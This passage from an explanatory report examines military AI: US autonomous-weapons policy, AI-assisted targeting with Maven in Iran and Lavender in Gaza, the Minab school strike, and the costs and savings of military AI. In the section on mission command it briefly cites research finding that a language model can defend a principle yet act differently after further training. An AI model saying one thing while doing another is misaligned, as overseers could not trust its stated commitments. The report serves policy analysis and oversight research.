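Senior officials must also approve certain weapons before formal development and again before fielding, though the deputy secretary can waive this for urgent military need. Ordinary semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review, as are supervised systems that defend bases and crewed ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, as Patriot does. In March 2019, more than six years after the directive first appeared, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review (DefenseScoop,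 2023).

The directive sets no minimum time for a decision, no maximum number of weapons per supervisor, and no required level of understanding for the supervisor. Allied wording is hardly more precise. The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes Britain's standard as "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's as "appropriate levels of judgment and care".

Directive 3000.09 provides a route for approving weapons with no human in the loop, but officials sometimes describe it as stricter than that. In *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" when forces use autonomous capabilities.

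The update the White House ordered on 5 June 2026 was due by 3 September, with yearly reviews to follow. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, though it may have issued one without making it public. A 2023 law requires the defence secretary to notify Congress's defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days. A House committee's defence bill for 2027 would extend the directive to mission planning and target selection, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The directive would then cover software whose recommendations a person still approves, where automation bias is the main danger.

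### The revised targeting doctrine

While the directive awaited its update, US doctrine was moving towards supervision by veto. Bloomberg reported on 25 June 2026, citing internal documents, that the Pentagon had approved a new version of its joint targeting doctrine in April. Amoussou (2026), in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, writes that the change opens the way to a larger role for AI in designating targets. The public can read only the 2018 edition.

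As quoted by Wondrasek, the new text anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and describes them as an evolution from systems with a human in the loop. The aim is to raise the tempo of operations. The text also warns against overreliance on AI output without human oversight and acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas, but according to Wondrasek it offers no ethical guidelines to resolve them.

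Wondrasek concludes that the doctrine ends the assumption that a human always pulls the trigger. The quoted phrase doesn't quite establish that, because an "action" could be moving a surveillance drone as well as launching a missile. Doctrine also guides commanders without replacing the directive. The *Air Force Doctrine Quarterly Newsletter* (2026) confirms that U.S. Air Force targeting doctrine now includes updates from the joint publication, so the changes are reaching the services. They are somewhat in tension with President Trump's comments to Time magazine in the month the Pentagon approved them. Asked about AI in the chain of command, Trump said that a human would always make lethal decisions (Good Morning America, 2026).

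### Whether a human must always decide

Many people think it is wrong to let a machine decide to kill, even if it makes fewer mistakes than a human would. In May 2026, Pope Leo XIV wrote in an encyclical that people must not hand over to AI any decision to kill, or any other decision that can't be undone. On this view, a human should at least recognise that the target is a person before deciding to kill them.

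In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that a just war requires someone who can answer for each death. If a weapon makes choices that neither its programmers nor its commander could predict or control, he argued, it would be unfair to blame them and meaningless to blame the machine. A common reply is that a commander who launches an unpredictable weapon into a town is to blame for launching it. This reply is convincing when the commander was reckless but less convincing when the commander took every reasonable precaution, though it is also harder to blame a careful commander for an accident with an ordinary missile.

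The legal argument for human supervision is that people must carry out the duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution. It supports keeping someone in a position to do so, but it doesn't obviously require them to approve every shot. According to a CNN report carried by KTVZ, the law makes commanders responsible for lethal targeting decisions without explicitly limiting where they may use AI in reaching them. Lawyers disagree about how far ahead a commander can judge proportionality. An hour ahead may be reasonable in open desert but far too long in a market town.

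Opponents of a universal requirement argue that it would lose battles and get soldiers killed. CSIS calculates that a single Ukrainian or Russian strike with a first-person-view drone takes three to six people, including a pilot and a commander who decides whether to attack. Flying 1,000 such drones at once would take 3,000 to 6,000 people, many within range of enemy fire. CSIS wants to move people back to remote stations and eventually onto the loop, and it expects there to be more data than human operators can process anyway. Retired Lieutenant General Ross Coffman told Task & Purpose that US adversaries are developing weapons that detect movement and fire automatically.

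That is a strong argument about labour and speed, but it does not show that the strikes would be as accurate. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that machines might eventually follow the law of war better than soldiers do, because a machine that doesn't fear for its life can wait before firing. The idea has some appeal, since the Patriot battery shot down the Tornado in self-defence. But it depends on software that can identify when waiting is right, and Patriot's software caused the error.

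The two camps' positions on some weapons are closer than their slogans. Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, has called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects no one can adequately predict. It would accept other autonomous weapons with limits on their targets, area and duration of use. Few people insist on individual approval when a ship's guns fire at incoming missiles on the open sea. The hard cases are attacks on people and hunting for vehicles where civilians live.

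As a compromise, *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, recommends that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack. Commanders could obtain waivers, and time-critical defences would be exempt. The rule would be easy to audit and would stop the fastest rubber-stamping. But the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, and the exemption would presumably cover Patriot anyway. In the hypothetical shift above, reviewing each target for a minute still caught only a fifth of the mistakes. A minimum time helps only if the operator also has information that could change the decision.

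### Command instead of control

Hepworth and colleagues approach the problem through military organisation, drawing on Australian doctrine. In that doctrine, a commander holds responsibility, authority and accountability, and exercises them by deciding and leading. Control is narrower and concerns how subordinates carry out orders. Under their concept of "meaningful human command", people remain in command of machines but relax control over them. They note that the UN's group of experts on autonomous weapons has moved from "meaningful human control" to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which leaves more room for such arrangements.

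The commander would establish the intent, assign roles, set rules and constraints, and monitor progress. The commander can do the first three before combat starts, when there is time to think. A good commander of the 2003 Patriot batteries might have asked which missiles Iraq possessed and tightened the criteria accordingly. Monitoring still needs someone who can see what the machines are doing and intervene, so the proposal reduces supervision at machine speed but does not eliminate it.

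Mission command also rests on mutual trust between commander and subordinate, and on competence in the task at hand. An officer earns that trust over years and can lose a career by abusing it. Software can't be punished, and good results in one sector may not predict results in the next. A language model can explain its plan as fluently as a lieutenant, but Jose and Stastny found with coding exploits that a model can defend a principle and still behave differently after further training. A commander would need to see the machine act on the commander's intent in exercises, including some where following the order literally would defeat its purpose.

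## AI-assisted targeting in recent wars

The person who approves an air strike acts near the end of a long process that armed forces call the targeting cycle. By then, other people have used software to pick the target from thousands of places and to decide what to show the approver about it.

### The steps of a targeting cycle

Armies divide the targeting cycle in different ways, but it can be summarized in eight steps. AI can be used at every step, and an error in one can carry over to the next.

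| Step | Where AI can enter | An error that can pass on |
|---|---|---|
| Collect data | Merges images, intercepts and database records | A ten-year-old record sits beside this morning's images |
| Detect | Marks objects or buildings worth a look | Nobody looks at what the software missed |
| Identify | Proposes what the object is | A guess becomes a label, and later steps treat it as a fact |
| Rank | Scores targets by importance and suggests weapons | A wrongly labelled site moves to the top |
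| Check against the law and no-strike lists | Compares coordinates with lists of protected sites and estimates civilian deaths | A school that is missing from the list passes |
| Approve | Summarises the case for the commander | The summary omits the age of the data |
| Strike | Guides the weapon | The weapon hits the wrong building exactly |
| Assess | Compares images from before and after | Analysts record a destroyed building as a success |

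Later steps often miss an early error because they rely on the same records. Suppose 20 entries on a target list are out of date. If three reviewers check the list in turn against separate sources, and each catches half of the remaining errors, two or three errors remain. If all three use the same outdated database, all 20 remain.

In May 1999, long before anyone used AI for targeting, US bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's war over Kosovo, killing three people. The CIA had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency but put it at the wrong address. The databases that should have exposed the mistake still listed the embassy at its old location. One intelligence officer doubted the target and told colleagues, but the strike went ahead.

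### What Maven and Claude did in Iran

The main US targeting software is the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. It shows satellite images, drone video and intelligence records together on one screen. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that AI analyzes the data first and flags objects of interest, and analysts then check its labels. Some help of this kind is unavoidable. In 2022 the chief technology officer of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of the company's images. At that rate, keeping up would take about 31,000 analysts working every day.

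Maven also helps with later steps. Senior US officials said it identified top-priority targets in Iran and helped choose the weapons (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). The Business Standard's *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system* reports that Cameron Stanley, who leads the Pentagon's AI office, showed an audience how Maven could handle targeting in the Middle East and said the same work "literally took hours" when the programme began. According to the same article, Palantir says its software makes no lethal decisions and people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets.

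Accounts differ on what Anthropic's language model Claude did inside Maven. Kane and Chaudhry write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026) that Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise targets. The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* reports that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. According to Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026), Maven contained several prompts and workflows that developers had built with Claude.

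All three accounts could be accurate if Claude sorted and summarised material that officers then used to develop targets. But AFP reported in June that Grok, a model from Elon Musk's xAI, had also helped guide strikes on Iran. Without Maven's logs, nobody can assume that a given recommendation came from Claude.

### How many targets, and how long for each

Most accounts of the campaign cite two figures, about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 strikes in 38 days. Kane and Chaudhry take the first from a Washington Post article of 4 March 2026 and the second from Pentagon data that the trade publication Breaking Defense reported in May. On 8 April, the White House had already released a similar total of more than 13,000, but for targets hit rather than strikes. The two totals aren't interchangeable because one target can take several strikes.

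The first figure is ambiguous too. Kane and Chaudhry's 1,000 are targets that Central Command generated and prioritised with the software. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) reports that US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the same period. If both figures are right, either reviewers rejected almost nothing or many of the targets hit came from outside the software. Kane and Chaudhry also cite *Project Maven*, a book on the programme, for a pace of 5,000 targets in one day. That is probably how many targets the system can propose, since 13,000 targets in 38 days is an average of about 340 a day.

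One team reviewing 1,000 targets in 24 hours without a break would have 1.4 minutes for each, barely enough time to read the entry. Twenty teams sharing the work would have about 29 minutes per target, enough to compare the entry with recent images and look the place up on a public map. The number of teams is not public, so outsiders cannot judge from the tempo alone whether the review was adequate.

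Dividing a single day by the number of targets may also understate the time for reviewing each one, because planners can review fixed sites such as bases before a war starts. If they had spent the ten days before the war on the first day's list, one team would have had 14 minutes per target, and twenty teams sharing the list would have had nearly five hours. Planners can't get this head start on mobile missile launchers. Officials also told Bloomberg, whose investigation Torpey summarises, that the pace had reduced the time for additional confirmation.

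### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, at least one US missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran, according to a reconstruction by AP (2026). Torpey reports two Tomahawk cruise missiles. Airwars (2026), a group that investigates civilian casualties, counts at least 157 people killed, the vast majority of them children, and at least 95 wounded. Iranian officials have given totals above 175, and there is no agreed final count.

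The school building had once been part of a neighbouring base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Air Force Times reports that Amnesty International used satellite images to date the wall separating the two to sometime between 2013 and 2016. A 2018 image shows painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings, and the school had its own website. US databases still listed the site as military. In May, a US commander still described the school as being on an active cruise missile base, according to Stewart and Zengerle (2026).

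Soon after the strike, the weapons expert N. R. Jenzen-Jones told CNN that either an intelligence failure had left the target set out of date or someone had made a wrong decision later in the targeting cycle. Most of what has emerged since supports the first explanation. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that officers at Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. One analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.

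But people also made decisions later in the cycle that left the old record uncorrected. Three sources told CNN that officials had bypassed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence and that this contributed directly to the strike, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams reviewed the site beforehand. Even a team of ten couldn't have examined 1,000 targets carefully in a day, but it might have checked the buildings beside military bases in the weeks before.

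The New York Times reported in March that investigators had examined whether AI was to blame for the school strike in Iran. A week later, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former military officials and people familiar with the campaign who said people were at fault. In September, officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review told Bloomberg that staff had fed the Minab site into Maven along with other candidates, and that Maven had recommended it as a target for the first day. Some staff relied too heavily on the software and, for reasons that aren't clear, expected it to flag stale records or contradictions.

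These accounts are compatible. People had recorded the school as a base years earlier and never corrected the entry, and the software passed it on with a recommendation. On the evidence so far, no AI system itself identified the school as a base. Palantir told Bloomberg that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. If Maven was never meant to check the age of records, it worked as its designers intended and the staff were relying on a safeguard that didn't exist, which is closer to automation bias than to misalignment.

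No public evidence shows whether Claude or any other language model handled the Minab record, how Maven scored the site, who approved the strike, what that person saw or how long they had. No one can say whether the strike would have happened without Maven. An old record and a failed review were enough to cause the Belgrade bombing, but a slower process before the Minab strike would have left more time to find the 2019 note.

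The Pentagon's report might answer some of these questions. Investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April, according to Egypt Independent, and an official attributed the later delay to failures that went back years and involved several layers. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported in October that the Pentagon would withhold the report until after the November elections. The Pentagon does not appear to have released it by early December.

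The legal question doesn't depend on whether AI was involved. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. In September a fact-finding mission appointed by the UN Human Rights Council found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It also concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact. AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the White House and the State Department rejected the findings.

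In another case from 2026, a special operations analyst used a chatbot that invented a claim that a Chinese-flagged ship was carrying nuclear weapon components to Iran. US aircraft were already in the air when further checks showed that the claim was false. At Minab, by contrast, people introduced the error and later steps missed it.

### Lavender in Gaza

Israel used AI to find targets on a large scale from the start of the Gaza war in October 2023. The best-known account, by the journalist Yuval Abraham, appeared in April 2024 in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call. Abraham's sources were six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and spoke anonymously.

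Lavender, a software system, reportedly gave people in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. At its peak it marked about 37,000 people. Another system, the Gospel, proposed buildings as targets. A third, called "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a man marked as a target had entered his family home.

According to the officers, staff checked a sample of several hundred names early in the war and found that Lavender was right about 90% of the time. If that rate held for all 37,000 people on the list, about 3,700 were there by mistake. If the sample was 300 names chosen at random, the true number could plausibly have been between 2,400 and 5,000. The 90% figure measures only how often Israeli intelligence staff agreed with the software about a person's membership, and no outsider has checked their judgements.

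One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that the person was male. At that rate, one person could review the whole list in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. The check would catch a woman marked in error, but not a man who shared a militant's name or had taken over a militant's old phone.

The Israeli military replied that it uses no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people its forces may attack, and said that analysts must examine each target independently. It also denied having any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

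Both sides accept that the database exists, but they disagree about how officers used it. The written rules can't settle the dispute, because an army can require an independent examination while its officers spend 20 seconds on it. Logs showing how long each file was open and how many names reviewers removed could settle it.

The number of bystanders whom commanders were willing to kill probably mattered more than Lavender's much-discussed error rate. Abraham's sources said that in the first weeks of the war the army permitted 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on one junior militant. The New York Times reported in December 2024, from its own sources, that an order of 7 October 2023 had let officers risk killing up to 20 civilians per strike. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed but said its forces had obeyed the law.

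Suppose targeting software marks ten men as militants, nine of them correctly, and an army strikes all ten at home, killing five bystanders in each strike. The strikes kill 51 civilians: 50 bystanders and the man marked by mistake. Perfect software would have prevented the mistaken strike and its six civilian deaths. The other 45 deaths result from what the commanders permitted, and a more accurate or better-aligned machine would not have prevented them.

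### Whether faster targeting harms more civilians

The effect of speed depends largely on whether the target list grows. Suppose AI cuts the share of mistaken strikes from 4% to 2%. A force that needs to hit 3,000 targets then makes 60 mistakes instead of 120. But if easier and faster targeting leads the same force to hit 13,000 targets, it makes 260 mistakes.

The list of targets in Gaza seems to have grown. Abraham's sources said that in earlier wars the army had reserved strikes on homes for senior commanders, partly because each strike took so much work to prepare. Aviv Kochavi, who led the Israeli military until January 2023, said in an interview that year that its targeting software had produced 100 targets a day in the 2021 fighting, compared with about 50 a year in the past. The military attacked about half of the software's targets.

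The evidence from Iran is weaker. Kane and Chaudhry write that the tempo of the first day was more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. But the United States had different aims in 2026 and faced a larger country, so planners might have wanted a long target list even without AI.

Casualty totals don't isolate the effect of AI. In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported on an Israeli intelligence database that listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead as of May 2025. Gaza's health ministry had by then counted about 53,000 deaths, so named fighters made up about 17% of the total. The Israeli military said the figures were incorrect. Even if accurate, they would omit fighters Israel couldn't name and include deaths from shelling and ground combat in which Lavender may not have been used.

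### The case that AI can protect civilians

People make fatal targeting errors without AI. In August 2021, a US drone crew in Kabul followed an aid worker's car for hours, mistook its driver for an Islamic State bomber and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. An Air Force investigation attributed the error partly to confirmation bias. Software that assessed the car's stops independently of the crew's suspicion might have flagged that they fitted an aid worker's day equally well.

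In *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022), Larry Lewis and Andrew Ilachinski of CNA, a US research organisation, drew on past incidents to suggest how AI could help protect civilians. It could warn of civilians who had entered the area since the last check, recognise protected symbols such as a red cross, and notice when a crew had lost one vehicle and begun following another. They didn't measure how many deaths these uses would have prevented.

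Minab is the clearest example of an error that a simple program might have caught, since the school was on Google Maps. Some targeting experts hope that an automated comparison with public maps would flag such anomalies for a person to review, according to The Decoder. Palantir has since added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these functions had already caught some anomalies, but did not say how many or how serious they were.

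A check like this could take little staff time. Suppose 1% of 13,000 target records are badly out of date, and software finds 90% of those while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. It flags 117 of the 130 bad records and about 640 good ones. If an analyst needs half an hour to review each flag, the work takes about 380 hours, or ten hours a day over a 38-day campaign, and leaves 13 bad records instead of 130.

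In practice the software would miss more than this if the maps were wrong too, and an enemy could label its bases as schools. Staff might also become less careful because they expected the software to find the errors, as some apparently did before Minab. But an army that can find time to generate thousands of targets with AI can also find time to check them with it.

### What strike counts leave out

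On 2 March 2026, two days after the Minab school strike, Defence Secretary Hegseth called the campaign "the most lethal and precise air power campaign in history". The Intercept (2026) quotes him and notes that Central Command would not estimate the number of civilian deaths. Precision in this sense means that a weapon hits its intended point of impact, so the strike on the school was precise if the UN mission is right about where the weapon was aimed.

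The White House's tally from April lists targets by type, including more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial targets. It counts the targets US forces hit but doesn't measure how much capability Iran lost. Even a count of destroyed equipment can be badly wrong. NATO first claimed to have destroyed about 120 Serbian tanks from the air in 1999 and later revised this to 93, but Newsweek reported that a US team searching on the ground found 14.

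Even an accurate count would be only a proxy for success, as the body count was in Vietnam. Israel struck tens of thousands of targets in Gaza and killed many Hamas commanders, but when a ceasefire began in October 2025, Hamas fighters soon returned to the streets of areas that Israeli troops had left. The number of strikes was a poor guide to whether Hamas would survive. This doesn't show that AI-assisted targeting failed, because nobody knows how a slower campaign against fewer targets would have ended.

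To settle the disputes about accuracy and review, an inspector would need a record of each target, including those that reviewers rejected. It would list the age and source of the data, what the software proposed, how long each reviewer spent and what they changed. To show the effect on civilians, it would also need the expected number of civilian deaths and an estimate of the actual number by someone outside the attacking unit. The inspector could then compare targets that the software proposed with similar ones that people found without it.

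The effect of AI targeting on the war is harder to measure. Analysts would need to track the enemy's missile launches, repairs and supplies for weeks after the strikes, and compare areas that US or Israeli forces bombed heavily with similar areas they bombed less. Armies have good reasons to keep much of this secret during the fighting, but they could show it to inspectors with security clearances. The Pentagon has instead scrapped one of its databases on civilian harm, so some records from Iran may never exist.

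## What military AI saves and what it costs

A force can become more efficient and less effective at the same time. Suppose new software cuts the drone unit's cost per destroyed truck from $10,000 to $5,000. If each truck carries 10 tonnes of supplies, the cost of stopping a tonne falls from $1,000 to $500. But if the enemy then moves most of its supplies to rail, and the remaining trucks carry an average of only 2 tonnes, the cost rises to $2,500 per tonne. The unit now spends less to destroy each truck but does less to keep supplies from the enemy's brigades.

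Claims about savings usually concern the cost per truck. CSIS calls the 1,000 targets on the first day in Iran a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, but that comparison measures the number of targets, not what the strikes achieved. *The More Dismal Science* (Lindsay, 2024) argues that more efficient prediction does not automatically make a military more effective. The United States had far more advanced forces than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, but won none of those wars decisively.

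### How much labour AI saves

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examines the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which developed its version of Maven through a series of exercises. It reports that the corps, with "roughly 20 people", matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq invasion's targeting cell, which had "more than two thousand staff members" and which many regard as the most efficient in US history.

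The study gives no method or source for this comparison and does not define "performance". The 2003 cell was also fighting a war. Most importantly, the 20 people are only those in the corps's cell. At least 21 companies, and perhaps as many as 70, helped build the software. Some sent engineers to work beside the soldiers, and some did unpaid work or took a loss. If each company supplied just five people, that would add 105 to 350 people. The saving is probably still large because many units can use the same software, but the evidence does not support a hundredfold cut in labour.

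The Pentagon's main AI tool for office work is GenAI.mil, a website that has offered staff commercial language models since December 2025. Officials' figures for its use are hard to reconcile. In June, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said that 1.5 million people were using AI every day (*1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*, DefenseScoop, 2026). In September, another official said that 1.7 million people had ever used the site and about 500,000 used it nearly every day (*GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*, Harper, 2026). The same week, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a weekly total higher than that all-time figure.

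The number of prompts suggests lighter use. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) reported 57 million prompts from 1.3 million users by late May. That is about 44 prompts per user in five and a half months, or roughly 350,000 a day across the department.

The figures for time saved are mostly anecdotal. Michael said that AI could draft a report to Congress in five hours that would otherwise take 200. The Pentagon owed Congress about 1,400 reports in 2020, up from 500 in 2000, according to Fortune (2026). If AI saved 195 hours on each, it would save 273,000 hours a year, or about 150 full-time jobs in a workforce of some three million. Michael did not say how much of the five hours was for checking. Congress demands reports partly to make officials examine a programme, and a draft that nobody in the office has thought through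 may not serve that purpose. The CDAO, the Pentagon's digital and AI office, claims that its policy search tool often cuts research from months to hours, again without a published measurement.

AI has a longer record in logistics. In the early 1990s the US military used a planning program called DART to schedule the movement of troops and supplies. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) calls this the military's first significant use of AI. DARPA officials later claimed that DART had repaid the agency's previous thirty years of spending on AI research.

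Predictive maintenance, which means replacing a part when data suggest it will soon fail, has proved harder. *Leveraging Human–Machine Teaming* (Kaushal, Lynch and colleagues, 2024) lists it among the promising uses of AI but warns of barriers to the wide use of such innovations. GAO found in 2022 that the US military services had made limited progress with it, despite a long-standing policy to adopt it, and did not consistently track the results.

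### Why the work moves

*Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2022) offers a reason why AI might save less labour than its users expect. A decision needs data, a prediction, a judgement and an action. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as whether the object under the netting is a truck. Judgement means deciding what matters and how much, such as how many missed trucks are worth one civilian's life. Machine learning lowers the cost of prediction, which makes the good data and human judgement used with it more valuable, just as cheaper bread raises the demand for butter.

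Suppose an analyst needs ten minutes to find a vehicle in drone footage and five minutes to decide what to do about it. Forty vehicles take ten hours. If software does all the finding, they take three hours and twenty minutes. But the software also finds vehicles that the analyst would not have had time to look for. If it presents 200 a day, deciding about them takes nearly 17 hours. The software saves labour only if it presents fewer than 120 a day, because deciding about 120 takes the original ten hours.

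How far a force can automate a task depends on its data and on whether anyone can settle the judgement in advance. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, an earlier version of the argument, sort military tasks this way:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear goal** | Machines do well: logistics, administration | Automation is risky: targeting errors |
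| **Difficult judgement** | People and machines work together: intelligence, planning | People do better: strategy, command |

Automation concentrates decisions at the top when commanders can settle the judgement beforehand, because one rule then covers thousands of cases. Otherwise, more decisions fall to junior staff, who need to understand both the politics of the operation and the software's weaknesses. An enemy also has reason to corrupt the data, or to change its own behaviour so that old data no longer apply.

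Much of the evidence since 2022 fits this argument. Soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps noticed that changing weather was making Maven's algorithms less accurate, and operators switched some of them off. Both steps required people who could recognize a correct answer. At Minab, the weak points were an old database entry and too few reviewers. By June, 50,000 people had signed up for GenAI.mil training, and there was still a waiting list.

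In 2020 Goldfarb and Lindsay could describe nearly every AI success as successful prediction, but two later developments complicate the argument. Language models can now interpret a commander's plain-language order, and the best of them usually made lawful choices in the war scenarios that Li and colleagues set. A model that predicts what a careful commander would decide replaces part of the commander's judgement with prediction. Someone must still choose which commander the model should imitate, but that takes far fewer people than deciding every case.

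The other difficulty is that armies don't always pay for what has become more valuable. Goldfarb and Lindsay's theory predicts that judgement will be worth more, but a government that wants quick savings may cut it anyway. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes how AI could, "in a perfect world", give people more time for matters such as compliance with the law of war. Central Command, however, went to war with one person on a civilian-harm team that used to have ten.

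### Costs that the savings leave out

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026) examined 13 AI purchases by four US agencies, including four purchases by the Pentagon. The sample was small and deliberately varied, so it doesn't represent government AI as a whole, but it shows what the money is spent on.

The Army wanted targeting software for the XM-30, an infantry combat vehicle with a minimal crew. It received proposals with licence fees of around $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year for the fleet. Over twenty years, the fees would add about $6 million to the purchase price of each vehicle. The Army refused and is looking for cheaper terms.

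Officials from Project Linchpin, which is building shared AI infrastructure for the Army, told GAO that buyers often budget for training a model but overlook the computing needed to run it afterwards. Each answer from a model uses computing power, so the bill grows with use. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in September that the spread of AI into everything "scares me" because there isn't enough computing capacity. He called for models no larger than each task requires. Secret work costs more because it has to run on separate, isolated systems.

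Haste adds other costs. To get Maven quickly, the Pentagon first funded it without well-defined requirements, and officials then found they could not hold suppliers to their weekly deliverables. Maven's managers also struggled to work out which rights to data and designs they would need in order to keep later contracts competitive. All the agencies were short of data scientists and software engineers who could judge a supplier's offer, so the labour that AI saves in one office may be cheaper than the labour it requires in another.

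Three of the 13 projects have ended, none of them the Pentagon's. The Department of Veterans Affairs dropped one, which searched survey answers for signs of suicide risk, because the improvement was too small to justify the extra cost. Ending a poor project is good management, but an estimate of savings should subtract what the failed projects cost.

A hypothetical budget shows how these items add up. Suppose software lets an office replace 30 analysts who each cost $150,000 a year. In the second column, ten such offices share the cost of retraining and testing one model.

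| Millions of dollars a year | One office alone | Each of ten offices |
|---|---|---|
| Salaries saved | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Licences | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Computing | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Labelling data and retraining | −1.5 | −0.15 |
| Testing | −0.5 | −0.05 |
| Four analysts to check false alarms | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| **Net saving** | **0.1** | **1.9** |

A single office barely breaks even, but ten offices sharing one model come out well ahead if their footage is similar enough. This is the best economic argument for large shared systems such as Maven, which now has more than 100,000 users, according to Harper.

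The net saving also depends on the supplier. Once the 30 analysts have left, the supplier could raise each office's licence fee by almost $1.9 million before rehiring them became cheaper, and by more if training replacements took a year. An army can limit such increases by owning its data, so that a competitor can take over. Paying by use instead of by licence can also help. The agency that runs a chatbot service for the whole US government chose to price by use because it expects most employees to use the service lightly. The same reasoning may apply to GenAI.mil, where use comes to 44 prompts per person.

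### Prosperity

Military AI can help or harm the civilian economy, and spending on it is rising quickly. Mishra and colleagues cite estimates that the world's armed forces spent $4.6 billion on AI in 2022 and $9.2 billion in 2023, and would spend $38.8 billion by 2028. The last figure looks low, or covers a narrower category of spending, since the Pentagon alone has requested close to $30 billion for AI supercomputers and related infrastructure in fiscal 2027.

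That request is small compared with the more than $250 billion that companies invested in AI in 2024, according to a Stanford estimate that GAO cites. But it is about three times the annual budget of the National Science Foundation, which funds much of America's basic research. Congress might otherwise have spent the money on other weapons or civilian science, or borrowed less. Chips, electricity and engineers are also scarce, so a military order can delay a civilian one even if the budget is ample. Michael worries that local opposition to data centres will hold the Pentagon back, though the residents who object are among the citizens the Pentagon protects.

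Armed forces have gained a great deal from civilian industry. Companies produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, and before GenAI.mil the Pentagon relied largely on what one official called "homebrew" models. Governments that could never afford to train a leading model can now license one. Civilian industry has gained from military research money too, which helped to create the internet, satellite navigation and early AI. The economists Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen found that when governments in rich countries raised research spending by 10%, often for defence, companies raised their own by about 5%. Today's spending may do less for civilian industry, because buying chips and licences is not research.

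Trade suffers when foreign customers see a company as an arm of its government. Chinese law compels companies to cooperate with state security agencies on request, and several Western governments have excluded the Chinese company Huawei from their mobile networks. The United States also cut off Huawei's supply of advanced chips, and the company's revenue fell by 29% in 2021. The damage is sometimes smaller. After Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 that US intelligence agencies were collecting data from American technology companies, a Washington think tank predicted that US cloud providers would lose $22–35 billion in three years. The providers kept growing quickly, probably because customers had few good alternatives.

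AI could face similar restrictions. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) warns that as civilian AI becomes more useful in war, governments may restrict the movement of researchers, research and AI services. The argument for such limits is that losing a war, or failing to deter one, would harm prosperity far more than losing exports would. This argument is strongest for a few products with a clear military use and much weaker for general research, where a country also loses foreigners' contributions.

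### What spare capacity is for

The easiest savings to find come from cutting people and equipment that seem idle. Suppose a headquarters has ten reviewers who can each check 20 flagged targets a day. The software flags 120 on an ordinary day, so six reviewers could do the work, and cutting the other four would save $600,000 a year.

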